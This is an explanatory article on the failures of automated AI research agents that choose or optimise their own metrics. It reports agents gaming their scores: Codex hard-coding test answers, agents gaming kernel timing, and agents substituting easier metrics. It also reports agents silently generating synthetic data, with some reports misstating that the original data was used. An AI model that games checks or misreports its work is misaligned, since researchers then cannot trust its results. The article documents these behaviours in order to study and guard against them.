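# Why automated research is unreliable when a language model chooses what to optimise

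## The automated research loop and its target

Automated research is the use of AI systems to come up with research ideas, code and run experiments, interpret the results and write papers about them. Most current systems rest on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. The model is called an agent when developers run it in a loop and give it tools, such as a code editor and a computer that runs experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "autonomous research agent" for a system that chooses its own next action in at least one stage of the work. These systems already produce many papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

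A system that runs experiments unattended needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. It usually uses a metric, a rule that turns the outcome of an experiment into a number. The system's optimisation target is the quantity it tries to raise or lower, and it keeps or discards changes based on that quantity. If a person asks for an "improvement" without specifying the target, the language model chooses one, and the run can then improve that target without answering the person's question.

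### One cycle of autoresearch

The best-known loop is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project for improving the training of a language model on a single graphics processor. Its author, Andrej Karpathy, was a founding employee of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. Three files matter. `program.md` holds instructions in ordinary English, which a person writes and revises. `train.py` holds the model and the code that trains it, and the agent may change anything in it. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the code that scores the result, and the agent may not touch it. One cycle runs as follows:

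1. The agent reads the instructions, the current script and the results so far.
2. It edits `train.py`, for instance by changing the model's architecture or the amount of text it processes at each step.
3. The script trains a model for exactly five minutes.
4. The fixed code in `prepare.py` scores that model.
5. If the score beats the best one so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version. Then it starts again.

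The score is validation bits per byte: the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. For a text of B bytes, split into tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁, t₂ and so on, it equals

−(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means fewer bits, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model cuts text into tokens.

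Each run takes five minutes, so the loop completes about 100 experiments in a night. Karpathy left it running for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Critics replied that AutoML, an older field, had long used loops of this kind to tune models. The main difference is that AutoML systems tend to try random or evolutionary variations, whereas this agent writes arbitrary code and can draw on published research for ideas.

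Karpathy chose the target before the agent started. He notes that the loop finds the best model for a particular machine within the time budget, and that results from different machines are not comparable. The agent was therefore seeking the lowest bits per byte after five minutes on one processor, which is a much narrower target than "a better language model". It would reject a design that learns slowly at first, even if that design would be the best after five hours. The trial on the larger model tested whether progress on the narrow target carried over to the broader one, and in that case it largely did.

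Karpathy also made the more general claim, quoted by Kahn, that agents can do this for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". The phrase "you care about" matters because the loop begins after someone has worked out which metric that is, and none of its five steps revisits the choice.

### A request to "improve" something

Many requests are much less specific. Suppose someone asks an agent only to "improve" a question-answering system. The system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. On 500 test questions with known answers, it gets 350 right, or 70%.

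The agent could try to raise that accuracy. It could make the system faster. It could work on retrieval recall, which here means the share of questions for which the search step fetches a passage containing the answer. Or it could hand the answers to a judge model, a language model that scores the output of another model, and try to raise the judge's rating. Any of these would be an improvement in the ordinary sense of the word. The request is an underspecified objective: several metrics satisfy its wording equally well, though they can rank results differently. Invented numbers for three possible changes show how:

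| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Retrieval recall | Judge's rating (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 70% | 4.0 | 80% | 7.0 |
| Fetch 20 passages instead of 5 | 73% | 6.5 | 91% | 7.0 |
| Use a smaller model to write answers | 68% | 1.5 | 80% | 6.6 |
| Write longer, more confident answers | 69% | 5.0 | 80% | 8.1 |

The same model happens to rank first on accuracy and recall here, but a different model ranks first on each of the other two metrics. The smaller model is worse for a pharmacist checking doses, but it may be the only change worth having for a shop whose customers close the chat window after three seconds. The agent cannot tell from the word "improve" which of these people it is working for.

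Machine-learning researchers divide their data by use. A system learns from training data. Validation data are kept out of training and used to compare versions during the work. Test data are used for one measurement at the end, after all the choices have been made. If the agent keeps or discards changes according to the score on the 500 questions, those questions are validation data, even if the file is labelled "test". Getting a final score unaffected by the search then requires a holdout, meaning data the search never uses. Autoresearch uses validation data to decide which changes to keep. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts the loop to economic forecasting and adds a holdout.

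Suppose a changed system gets 360 questions right where the original got 350. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the change had no real effect. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold they set beforehand, usually 5%. A significant difference may still be too small to matter. P-hacking means trying many analyses, subsets of data or metrics and reporting the one that comes out significant, which makes the p-value meaningless. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, compare p-hacking to running many methods on the test data and reporting only one that did well.

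### From the loop to a finished paper

Autoresearch produces a better script and a log. Other systems cover more of the research process, from choosing a question to writing a manuscript, and leave more of the decisions to a model.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) describes a system that needs only a broad topic from a person. A language model proposes research ideas, searches a database of published papers to see whether they are new, and fills in a template with a title, a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and the likely risks. The template has no separate field for the measure of success. A managing agent then takes the idea through four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. The prompts steer the model towards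 datasets on Hugging Face, a public repository.

Within each stage, the system searches a branching tree of experiments. Each node is one script with its plan, results and plots. A model writes the plan and the code, the computer runs the code, and the system marks the node as buggy if the code fails. A language model decides which working node to develop further by looking at the metrics, how training progressed and the quality of the plots, whereas autoresearch compares two numbers. A language model also picks the node that the next stage starts from. The system repeats runs to calculate averages and standard deviations. At the end, a model writes the paper and another, which can read images, checks the figures.

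Yamada and colleagues submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. People had chosen the three ideas from about forty and, for each idea, had picked the best of several manuscripts. When the team checked the code for the successful paper, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the test scores partly measured memorisation.

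*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person supplies the research idea. Agents with job titles such as "PhD" and "Postdoc" review the literature, then agree on which models to build and which datasets to use. A coding module writes a program, edits it line by line or replaces it, and has three attempts to repair a program that won't run. A language model scores each working program from 0 to 1 by how closely the code and its output match the plan, and the module builds on the highest-scoring ones. Since agents also wrote the plan, a program can get a full score for correctly computing a badly chosen metric. Other agents write the report, and an automated reviewer grades it using a large conference's criteria. A person checks the work after each step in "co-pilot" mode, but nobody checks it in autonomous mode.

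Both systems ran on language models from 2024. Today's models are much stronger, so the quality of the systems' papers is a poor guide to what a pipeline could write now. But the design determines where a model makes a choice, so a stronger model in the same design would face the same choices.

### How a model comes to set the target

A model often sets the target just by interpreting a vague request. Schmidgall and colleagues, for example, asked Agent Laboratory whether image transformers are more or less sensitive to pixel noise than convolutional networks, an older kind of image-recognition model. "Sensitive" could mean the accuracy lost at one level of noise, the level at which accuracy collapses, or how far the model's confidence shifts. An agent has to choose one of these meanings to write the code. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, deliberately left more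 of these choices to the model. In their one successful attempt at an automated paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments, chose the baselines (the existing methods to beat) and defined the metrics, while humans gave high-level approval at that stage.

A request may instead give the model a list of options to choose from. The owner of the question-answering system might list accuracy and recall as acceptable measures, or supply ten sets of questions and ask for results on four. Luo and colleagues used lists of this kind to test both of the systems above. Choosing a dataset sets the target just as choosing a metric does, because a score of 70% means something different on hard questions than on easy ones.

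When a judge model gives the score, there may be no formula at all, and nobody can write down in full what earns a high rating. Such a rating can differ widely from human judgment, as it did with Agent Laboratory's automated reviewer. On 500 human-written conference submissions, the reviewer had predicted acceptance about as well as human reviewers do, with 65% accuracy against their 66%. But it gave Agent Laboratory's own papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while ten volunteer doctoral students gave them 3.8. Schmidgall and colleagues put the average accepted paper at NeurIPS, the conference whose criteria they borrowed, at about 5.9, just below the automated reviewer's average and two points above the students'. Fifteen papers and ten readers make a small sample, but the gap is wide, and it appeared when the reviewer went from scoring human-written papers to scoring machine-written ones.

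Finally, a model can replace a stated target. Luo and colleagues saw systems substitute other metrics for the ones the user had specified. The workshop paper from The AI Scientist-v2 shows a similar shift in its data. The original idea named two established benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, along with translation and another language task, but the finished paper reported results on synthetic arithmetic expressions. In the question-answering case, an agent that finds the full evaluation slow might score each change on only the first 50 questions. That swap would be hard to spot because the word "accuracy" would appear in both the request and the final report.

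### Targets that a person fixes

In several of the clearest successes of automated discovery, the model did not choose what to optimise. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves computer programs, requires a metric that a human expert defines in advance, and Trehan and Chopra give this requirement as a reason for wanting a different design. Ding and colleagues group AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, which runs every program the model proposes through an executable check, and with theorem proving in languages such as Lean, where software verifies each step of a proof. In all of these, a model generates candidates and an external check determines which ones count, but a person still has to pose the right problem or state the right theorem.

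Fixing a target also requires deciding how to weigh competing criteria. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran the loop on Amazon's book recommendations and found that "keep if metric improved" stops being well defined once criteria compete. If a version of the question-answering system gains two points of accuracy but takes twice as long, the rule doesn't determine whether to keep it until somebody decides how many seconds a point is worth. The Amazon team wrote down such an exchange rate for a system that sorts books into nested clusters. Its main score was 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3, where each L measures how alike the books are within clusters at one level of the hierarchy. The top level got half the weight because shoppers see it most often, and the team held the weights fixed across every run. When nobody writes the weights down, the agent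 still has to trade one criterion against another whenever it keeps or discards a change, and it can weigh them differently each time.

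## How a language model picks a metric when the request leaves it open

When a request names several acceptable metrics without ranking them, the system has to decide which ones to report. To test what drives that decision, Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 an invented task with two equally good metrics, changed the order in which the request listed them, and recorded which ones the systems reported. They ran a similar test on the choice of datasets. In a third experiment, designed to catch cheating, both systems replaced the data they were supposed to use.

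### A task with two equally good metrics

In the Symbolic Pattern Reasoning task, each example is a sequence of symbols. Each symbol is a triangle, square, circle or diamond, coloured red, green, blue or yellow. A hidden rule labels each sequence "accept" or "reject", and the system has to build a program that learns to predict the label from examples. The rule combines several conditions that must all hold. For example, it might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. A condition might also concern order, such as the first triangle coming before the first diamond.

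A language model's training text is likely to include well-known test sets and papers that report scores on them. On a familiar dataset, a system could score well from memory or pick a metric because everybody uses it there. An invented task has no published answers or customary metric. Luo and colleagues also wanted two metrics that gave a model no good reason to prefer either one. Existing metrics tend to differ in ways that justify a preference. For instance, squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily than absolute error does.

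They defined the shape complexity of a sequence, Cₛ, as the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4. Colour complexity, C_c, is the number of different colours. The two metrics are then

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ Cₛ(i) × correct(i) / Σ Cₛ(i)

colour-weighted accuracy = Σ C_c(i) × correct(i) / Σ C_c(i)

where correct(i) is 1 if the predicted label for sequence i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sums run over all the sequences. Plain accuracy is the same formula with every weight set to 1.

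Four invented sequences show how far the two can diverge:

| Sequence | Shape complexity | Colour complexity | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, red square, red circle, red diamond | 4 | 1 | right | wrong |
| Blue circle, blue diamond, blue triangle, blue square | 4 | 1 | right | wrong |
| Red triangle, green triangle, blue triangle, yellow triangle | 1 | 4 | wrong | right |
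| Green square, red square, yellow square, blue square | 1 | 4 | wrong | right |

The shape weights and the colour weights each add up to 10. Method A has a shape-weighted accuracy of (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8 and a colour-weighted accuracy of (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Method B scores 0.2 and 0.8. Both have a plain accuracy of 0.5. A paper that reported only the shape-weighted accuracy would make A look four times as good as B, and the task gives no reason to treat shapes as more important than colours.

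Luo and colleagues built a dataset of 20,000 training sequences, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The two metrics agreed on the training data, and the team made them disagree on the test data by corrupting some of its labels. In the "shape-flip" condition, they reversed the labels of 30% of the sequences that contained all four shapes, which hurts shape-weighted accuracy most. In the "colour-flip" condition, they did the same to sequences with all four colours. As a check, they ran a simple text classifier, which scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric under shape-flip, and 66.6% and 61.6% under colour-flip. A system could therefore make its own method look a few points better by reporting only the higher score.

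### Which metrics the systems reported

The team wrote one version of the request that named the shape metric first and another that named the colour metric first. They ran each system ten times under each combination of request and corruption. The table shows how many runs reported the shape metric alone, both metrics or neither. Neither system ever reported the colour metric alone, and Agent Laboratory reported the shape metric in every run.

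| Listed first | Metric hurt by the corruption | Agent Laboratory: shape only | Agent Laboratory: both | AI Scientist-v2: shape only | AI Scientist-v2: both | AI Scientist-v2: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Colour | Shape | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Colour | Colour | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where that metric was listed first. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The order mattered a great deal, but the system was not just choosing the first metric listed, or it would have reported the colour metric alone in the colour-first runs. Luo and colleagues do not explain this difference. The logs of the shape-first runs show that the system chose the shape metric while writing its first plan and kept to it until the end.

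The AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs (30% to 60%, depending on the condition) it reported neither. In those runs it used other measures, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted "accepts" that were right with the share of true "accepts" the program found. Sometimes it used metrics it had invented, or the training loss, which measures error on the data the program learned from and so can't show how well it handles new sequences.

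The request may have contributed to this, because it asked the systems to use "evaluation metrics like" the two weighted accuracies, which leaves room for others. But it later asked for the test performance on "the provided metrics", and runs that omitted one or both accuracies didn't fully report that.

### Was it cherry-picking?

Luo and colleagues looked for deliberate misuse, in which a system reports whichever metric makes its result look better, and found no evidence of it. Under shape-flip, such a system would have reported only the colour metric. None of the 40 runs did so, and 12 reported only the shape metric, which was the worse of the two. The timing also counts against misuse, because Agent Laboratory settled on the shape metric before it had any test scores to compare.

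One cell of the table is weak evidence to the contrary. When the colour metric came first, Agent Laboratory dropped it in three runs, all in the condition where it gave the worse score of the two metrics. But if the corruption made no difference, three such runs would still all fall in the same condition about one time in five.

The test gave the systems a fairly small incentive to prefer one metric, a gap of about three to five points on the simple classifier. It doesn't show what a system would do if one metric made its method look excellent and the other useless. It also doesn't rule out selective reporting in general. In another experiment, the same team found that both systems favoured runs with high test scores when choosing which to develop or report.

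### Which datasets the systems chose

For the dataset test, Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the symbol task and asked the systems to pick four on which to evaluate their method. Each version was harder than the last, with a more complicated rule, more kinds of symbol or longer sequences, and nothing made easier. The team gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run, so the only clue to difficulty was a "best earlier score" next to each name. The team had set these scores by hand, higher for the easier datasets.

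Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four of the 20 datasets on the list. A random choice would do so about once in 5,000 tries. Removing the earlier scores from the request barely changed this (79.6% of 927 choices). Because the team had shuffled the list, the first four were a random mix of easy and hard, and choosing them gave the system no advantage. Lists outside an experiment are rarely in random order. If a website sorts its datasets by popularity, a system with this habit will test every method on the four most popular.

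The AI Scientist-v2 behaved differently. The team had it write 1,000 research ideas without carrying them out, and then another 1,000 from a request that left out the earlier scores. Most of the ideas named no dataset, although the request had asked for a choice. Among those that did, the choices fell into five levels of difficulty as follows:

| Difficulty | Earlier scores hidden (308 ideas) | Earlier scores shown (350 ideas) | Change in percentage points |
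|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 47.1% | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 17.9% | 16.4% | −1.5 |
| Standard | 22.6% | 11.5% | −11.1 |
| Hard | 18.2% | 9.0% | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 23.3% | 15.9% | −7.4 |

The choices were spread almost evenly when the scores were hidden, as expected from a system with no basis for choosing. When the scores were shown, nearly half the choices were easy datasets, a skew that chance would almost never produce (p < 10⁻³⁰).

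This is clearly a bias towards easier datasets, as Luo and colleagues call it, but its cause is less clear. A new method will probably score high on a dataset where the earlier score was high, but it has less room to beat that score, which is what the systems were asked to do. They were also told to justify their choice partly by "how they align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to inviting a favourable selection. But that wording can't explain the shift if it stayed the same when the scores were removed. The stated aim was a method that generalises across rule complexity, vocabulary and sequence length, and a set of mostly easy datasets is a poor test of that.

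### Data the systems replaced

The third experiment was meant to catch systems that looked at the test answers while building their method. Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random, either in all the data or only in the validation and test sets, without telling the systems. Even a program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would disagree with the reversed labels, so its test accuracy could not exceed 80% or 70%. A score clearly above that limit would mean that the system had used the test answers or had not used the proper test set. Each system did 20 runs.

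Neither system looked at the test answers. (Kasirzadeh (2025), who co-wrote the study, says in a short talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that they did, but the paper's results don't support this.) The AI Scientist-v2 nonetheless reported 100% accuracy in three runs, 97.5% in a fourth and 80.3%, just over the 80% ceiling, in a fifth. In these five runs it had either used only part of the supplied data or generated new data, although the request included code for loading the full dataset. If it generated its own sequences, their labels would contain none of the reversals, which would explain a score of 100%.

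Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. In one, it evaluated its method on a subset of the data and scored 71%, above the ceiling of 70%. This can happen by luck on a small sample. On 500 sequences, a perfect program would typically score between 66% and 74%. In the other run, it generated a synthetic dataset and logged the reason as faster training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, below the ceiling, so the score alone would not have made a reader suspicious.

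The two Agent Laboratory papers and some of the papers from The AI Scientist-v2 did not disclose the change. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), some final reports apparently even stated that the analysis used the original dataset.

These replacements are more serious than the choice between two metrics, because the request left the metric partly open but specified the data completely, down to the code for loading them. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal scoring rewards quick routes to a high number and doesn't enforce the planned procedure. They also saw The AI Scientist-v2 invent datasets when its idea file didn't name one, so an omission in the plan can lead to made-up data a few steps later.

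### Why an arbitrary choice still matters

The conclusion can depend on which metric the system picks, and a reader who sees only one number can't tell that it does. This is a problem even if the shape metric is a good one and the system picks it for no particular reason, without deceiving anyone.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked each to test the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed. Each agent worked alone and chose its own measures. The middle half of their estimates for trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent counted the shares traded or their value in dollars explained 95% of the variation. The fund's price nearly tripled over the decade, so dollar volume grew much faster than share volume. Among agents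 that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a point.

The choice of measure even changed the direction of the answer when agents tested whether the market had become more efficient. Many agents used autocorrelation, the degree to which one price change predicts the next. Those that used only its size got a median trend of +1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign got −0.6%. Economists use both versions, so two agents asked only whether efficiency has changed could write competent papers with conflicting conclusions.

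Running a system several times exposes an arbitrary choice only if the choice varies from run to run. Agent Laboratory made the same choice 20 times out of 20. Gao and Xiao found that Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each had stable preferences for particular measures, and that much of the spread in the results came from differences between the two models. A team that ran one model ten times could get ten matching answers and mistake them for independent confirmation, when they all rest on the same unexamined choice. Reversing the list of metrics or switching to another model would be a better test than running the same model again. Review by other AI agents also didn't help much in Gao and Xiao's experiment, where the spread of estimates was almost unchanged after the agents had received written comments and revised their work.

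Arbitrary choices are also hard to catch with checks for cheating. A reviewer looking for suspiciously good numbers would have found nothing wrong with the ten runs in which Agent Laboratory reported only the metric that made its results look worse.

### Tests on newer models

Luo and colleagues tested two systems on one family of tasks, using 2025 language models. Their dataset results are fairly solid for those systems because they draw on hundreds of choices. Their metric results are less certain because each condition had only ten runs. If a system does something in three of ten runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 70%. Several groups have since examined related behaviour in newer models, but none of the studies described below varied the order of the metrics in a request.

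The nearest thing to a replication is *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), which tested seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 research tasks that each contained some temptation to misconduct. People graded the results against checklists written in advance. Each type of task had three examples, which gave 21 runs across the seven models. Two of the tasks reuse the symbol puzzle, one for the choice of datasets and one for the accuracy ceiling. Only one run failed on the choice of datasets, and none failed on the accuracy ceiling. No run hid unfavourable metrics when making a recommendation, such as whether to launch a new recommender system. In three further tasks the request specified the method, and two of these gave an exact formula for the metric. Only one of those 21 runs silently substituted something simpler.

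This record is much better than that of the two older systems, but we can learn little from it about arbitrary choice. On the symbol puzzle, an agent's selection of datasets failed the checklist if it included only the easiest or largest ones and the agent didn't mention how representative they were. An agent that took the first four names from the shuffled list would usually have passed.

Replacing missing data, however, remained common. When Yang and colleagues supplied a data file with column headings but no data, all seven models generated synthetic data and carried on. Across three tasks with missing data, each repeated three times, 36 of 63 runs finished with synthetic data, and 13 of those did not disclose it. The instructions had forbidden the agents to stop or report failure. Removing that pressure barely changed how often the agents used synthetic data (35 of 63 runs), but it reduced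 the number of runs that concealed it to two.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a far higher rate of metric substitution in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight combinations of model and agent software, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 tasks drawn mostly from recent scientific papers. In 68.1% of the 800 runs, they found that the agent replaced the metric the task required with one it could hit, which they call "metric misalignment". They class this as a planning failure, and Agent Laboratory also chose its metric during planning.

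Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Yang and colleagues gave the agents the metrics, either as a formula or as a finished table of results. In 70 of the 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues used, the agent got only a summary of earlier research and an unresolved problem, with no measure of success. Those tasks are much closer to requests that leave the metric open, but they also make the 68.1% harder to interpret. An AI judge assigned the labels, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when a task names no metric, the judge has to infer which one the task "required", so some of the 68.1% may be reasonable choices that the judge would not have made.

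Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, found at least one breach of research integrity in 299 of 300 runs by agents from 2026. More than half of the breaches were misdescribed work or overstated claims, so that figure is weak evidence about metric choice. One of the 14 kinds of violation they list, "experiment design gaming", covers an agent that, before seeing results, defines the task, metric, data or baselines in a way that favours its conclusion. Agent Laboratory also chose its metric before seeing results, but its choice did not favour any conclusion. No category covers an agent that picks one of several acceptable metrics for no reason, so an audit based on the list could pass such a run even if another metric would have reversed the conclusion.

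## What happens when an agent optimises a metric that misses the aim

Once a system has a metric, it keeps the changes that improve the score. If the metric leaves out part of what the person wanted, the score can rise while the result stays the same or gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart (1984), writing about monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management*, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. He first made the point in 1975.

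### How search separates the score from the aim

A metric usually tracks the aim over ordinary cases. Suppose the owner of the question-answering system wants correct answers and uses a judge model's rating as the metric. Longer answers are often more thorough, so among ordinary answers a judge that favours length will mostly rate the better ones higher. But an agent that tries hundreds of changes will eventually make every answer longer and more confident. In the invented figures given earlier, that change raised the judge's rating while accuracy fell slightly, because it produced a kind of answer that was rare before, in which extra length no longer made correctness more likely.

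How bad this gets depends on the errors in the metric. Write G for how well a candidate serves the aim, M for its score and ξ for the discrepancy, so that M = G + ξ. If G and ξ are independent and both follow a normal bell curve around zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²),

where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are the variances of G and ξ. If the variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. The score exaggerates the gain, but choosing by score still finds better candidates.

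If extreme errors in the metric are more common than extreme quality, most of the highest scores belong to ordinary candidates with a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that in this situation a higher score can go with lower quality among the top candidates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a harmless case, in which the metric stays informative however hard one optimises it.

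Nobody usually knows in advance which case applies. The bell curve is a risky assumption for an agent that can write any code it likes, because some programs score well for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which a metric can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Applied to the question-answering system, they are:

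- Regressional: the score contains some error, so the version that does best on 500 questions probably owes part of its lead to luck.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the normal range fails outside it. Fetching 20 passages instead of 5 might help, but fetching 2,000 would push retrieval recall close to 100% and bury the answer in irrelevant text.
- Causal: the metric and the aim go together without the first causing the second. If correct answers often cite a source, a judge may reward citations, but adding citations to wrong answers leaves them wrong.
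- Adversarial: someone games the metric. The agent could store the 500 correct answers in its program.

Only the last of these resembles cheating. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research similarly: the gap between the metric and the aim grows with optimisation pressure and is a property of the metric, whatever the optimiser intends.

### Amazon's book clusters

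Chandran and colleagues ran autoresearch on Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. One problem they met was metric fixation, in which an agent optimises its metric without checking whether it measures what the team wanted. They write that "the agent treats the metric as ground truth, not as a design choice".

The problem arose in the system that sorts books into nested clusters by giving each book a sequence of codes. Books that share their first code form a broad cluster, those that share the first two form a smaller one inside it, and so on. The score was the weighted coherence described earlier, which rises as the books within each cluster become more alike.

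The agent found that it could raise this score just by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes available at each level. More codes make smaller clusters, whose books tend to be more similar. Suppose there are 3 million books and three levels. With 64 codes at each level, there are 262,144 possible clusters at the deepest level, or about 11 books for each. With 256 codes, there are 16.8 million, far more than there are books. In Amazon's system, the clusters at the deep levels shrank to one book each, which made them useless to a shopper who wants to browse similar titles.

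The team then limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were, which gave them three criteria: coherence, genre purity (whether a cluster sticks to one genre) and median cluster size. Across 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no run met all three at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the criteria is inherent in the problem, and they designed a separate processing step outside the model to deal with it. They may be right, but they also report that their agents tend to make small changes to a known design and rarely leave it without outside direction, so the runs may have missed a design that meets all three criteria.

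The same project produced real gains. Its other system suggests six books that a customer is likely to buy next. After four engineer-weeks of manual work, the suggestions included the customer's next purchase 3.79% of the time. The agents raised this to an average of 6.18% across 11 test dates, 1.63 times the original figure, and to 6.90% on the best date.

The agent also noticed that the hand-tuned version left out about 83% of the catalogue, because it covered only books with a record of being bought with others. It built a fallback that places the missing books using their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and it didn't raise the score. The agent could see the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data. This shows that an agent given a metric can still work on problems that don't affect its score, although no agent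 in the project questioned the metric itself.

The gain in coherence, from 0.348 to 0.735, is harder to interpret. Most of it came in the first phase, when the score reached 0.691, partly because of larger codebooks. Neither system's score had yet been tested against customer behaviour, although pilots were under way.

### Memorised answers

A metric with a sensible formula can also miss the aim because of the data used to calculate it. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran the loop on a program for people memorising the Quran. The program receives an error-prone transcript of a recitation and must identify which verses the person recited and where each begins. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 did three runs each.

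Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude 0.078, where lower is better. The final Codex programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written into the code, largely as answers to particular test recordings, while the Claude programs had none. Two Codex runs scored slightly better than the official answers, which got 0.008 because two of the labels were inconsistent, so by that stage a lower score could hardly mean a better program.

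The team then reran the experiment with four changes. It added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and stopped runs from reading each other's work. The memorising stopped and the gap in the visible score disappeared. On the hidden test, Codex, which had gamed the open test, was slightly better than Claude at identifying and splitting verses, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121, though it failed to reject one recording that was not a recitation. Askarbekuly and colleagues made all four changes together, so they could not determine which mattered most.

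Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) describes experiments in which agents optimised code against public tests while the researchers kept a separate set of more realistic ones. The share of cases that improved on the public tests but not on the realistic ones rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

But a change in the agent can reduce the gap. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested a series of research agents, each descended from an earlier one through automated rewriting. The agents sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that do a graphics processor's calculations. Their only feedback was each kernel's speed in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train real models and measured how much of the gain remained. The first agent raised its score by gaming the measurement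 in 55% of 38 cases (about 21), a later one in 39%, and the last in 32% (about 12). The sample is small, and the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the fall. Still, the result suggests that the rate of gaming depends partly on the agent's design.

### An average that hides damage

Many metrics average over groups, places or types of question, so small gains elsewhere can hide a large loss in one of them. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a case in which an agent running GPT-5.5 had to improve the part of a global vegetation model that predicts how much land burns. The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, and an obvious fix was to lower the predictions. That improves the predictions for those regions but worsens them for the boreal forests of the far north, which do burn.

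The agent produced two serious candidates based on the same idea:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The candidates differ greatly in the boreal forests, even though the difference in their overall scores is within the evaluation's noise. If nine equally weighted regions improve by 0.010 each and the tenth falls by 0.086, the average still rises by 0.0004. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate would therefore keep the one that fails in the boreal forests.

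In this run, a separate monitoring program passed the regional results to a judge model, which rejected the top-scoring version, and the run accepted the gentler one. The judge was also GPT-5.5, so it differed from the agent in its role and the evidence it was given. Detailed instructions alone were not enough. In a run without the monitor, an agent whose instructions required regional checks found a useful mechanism but still made the results for the boreal regions worse.

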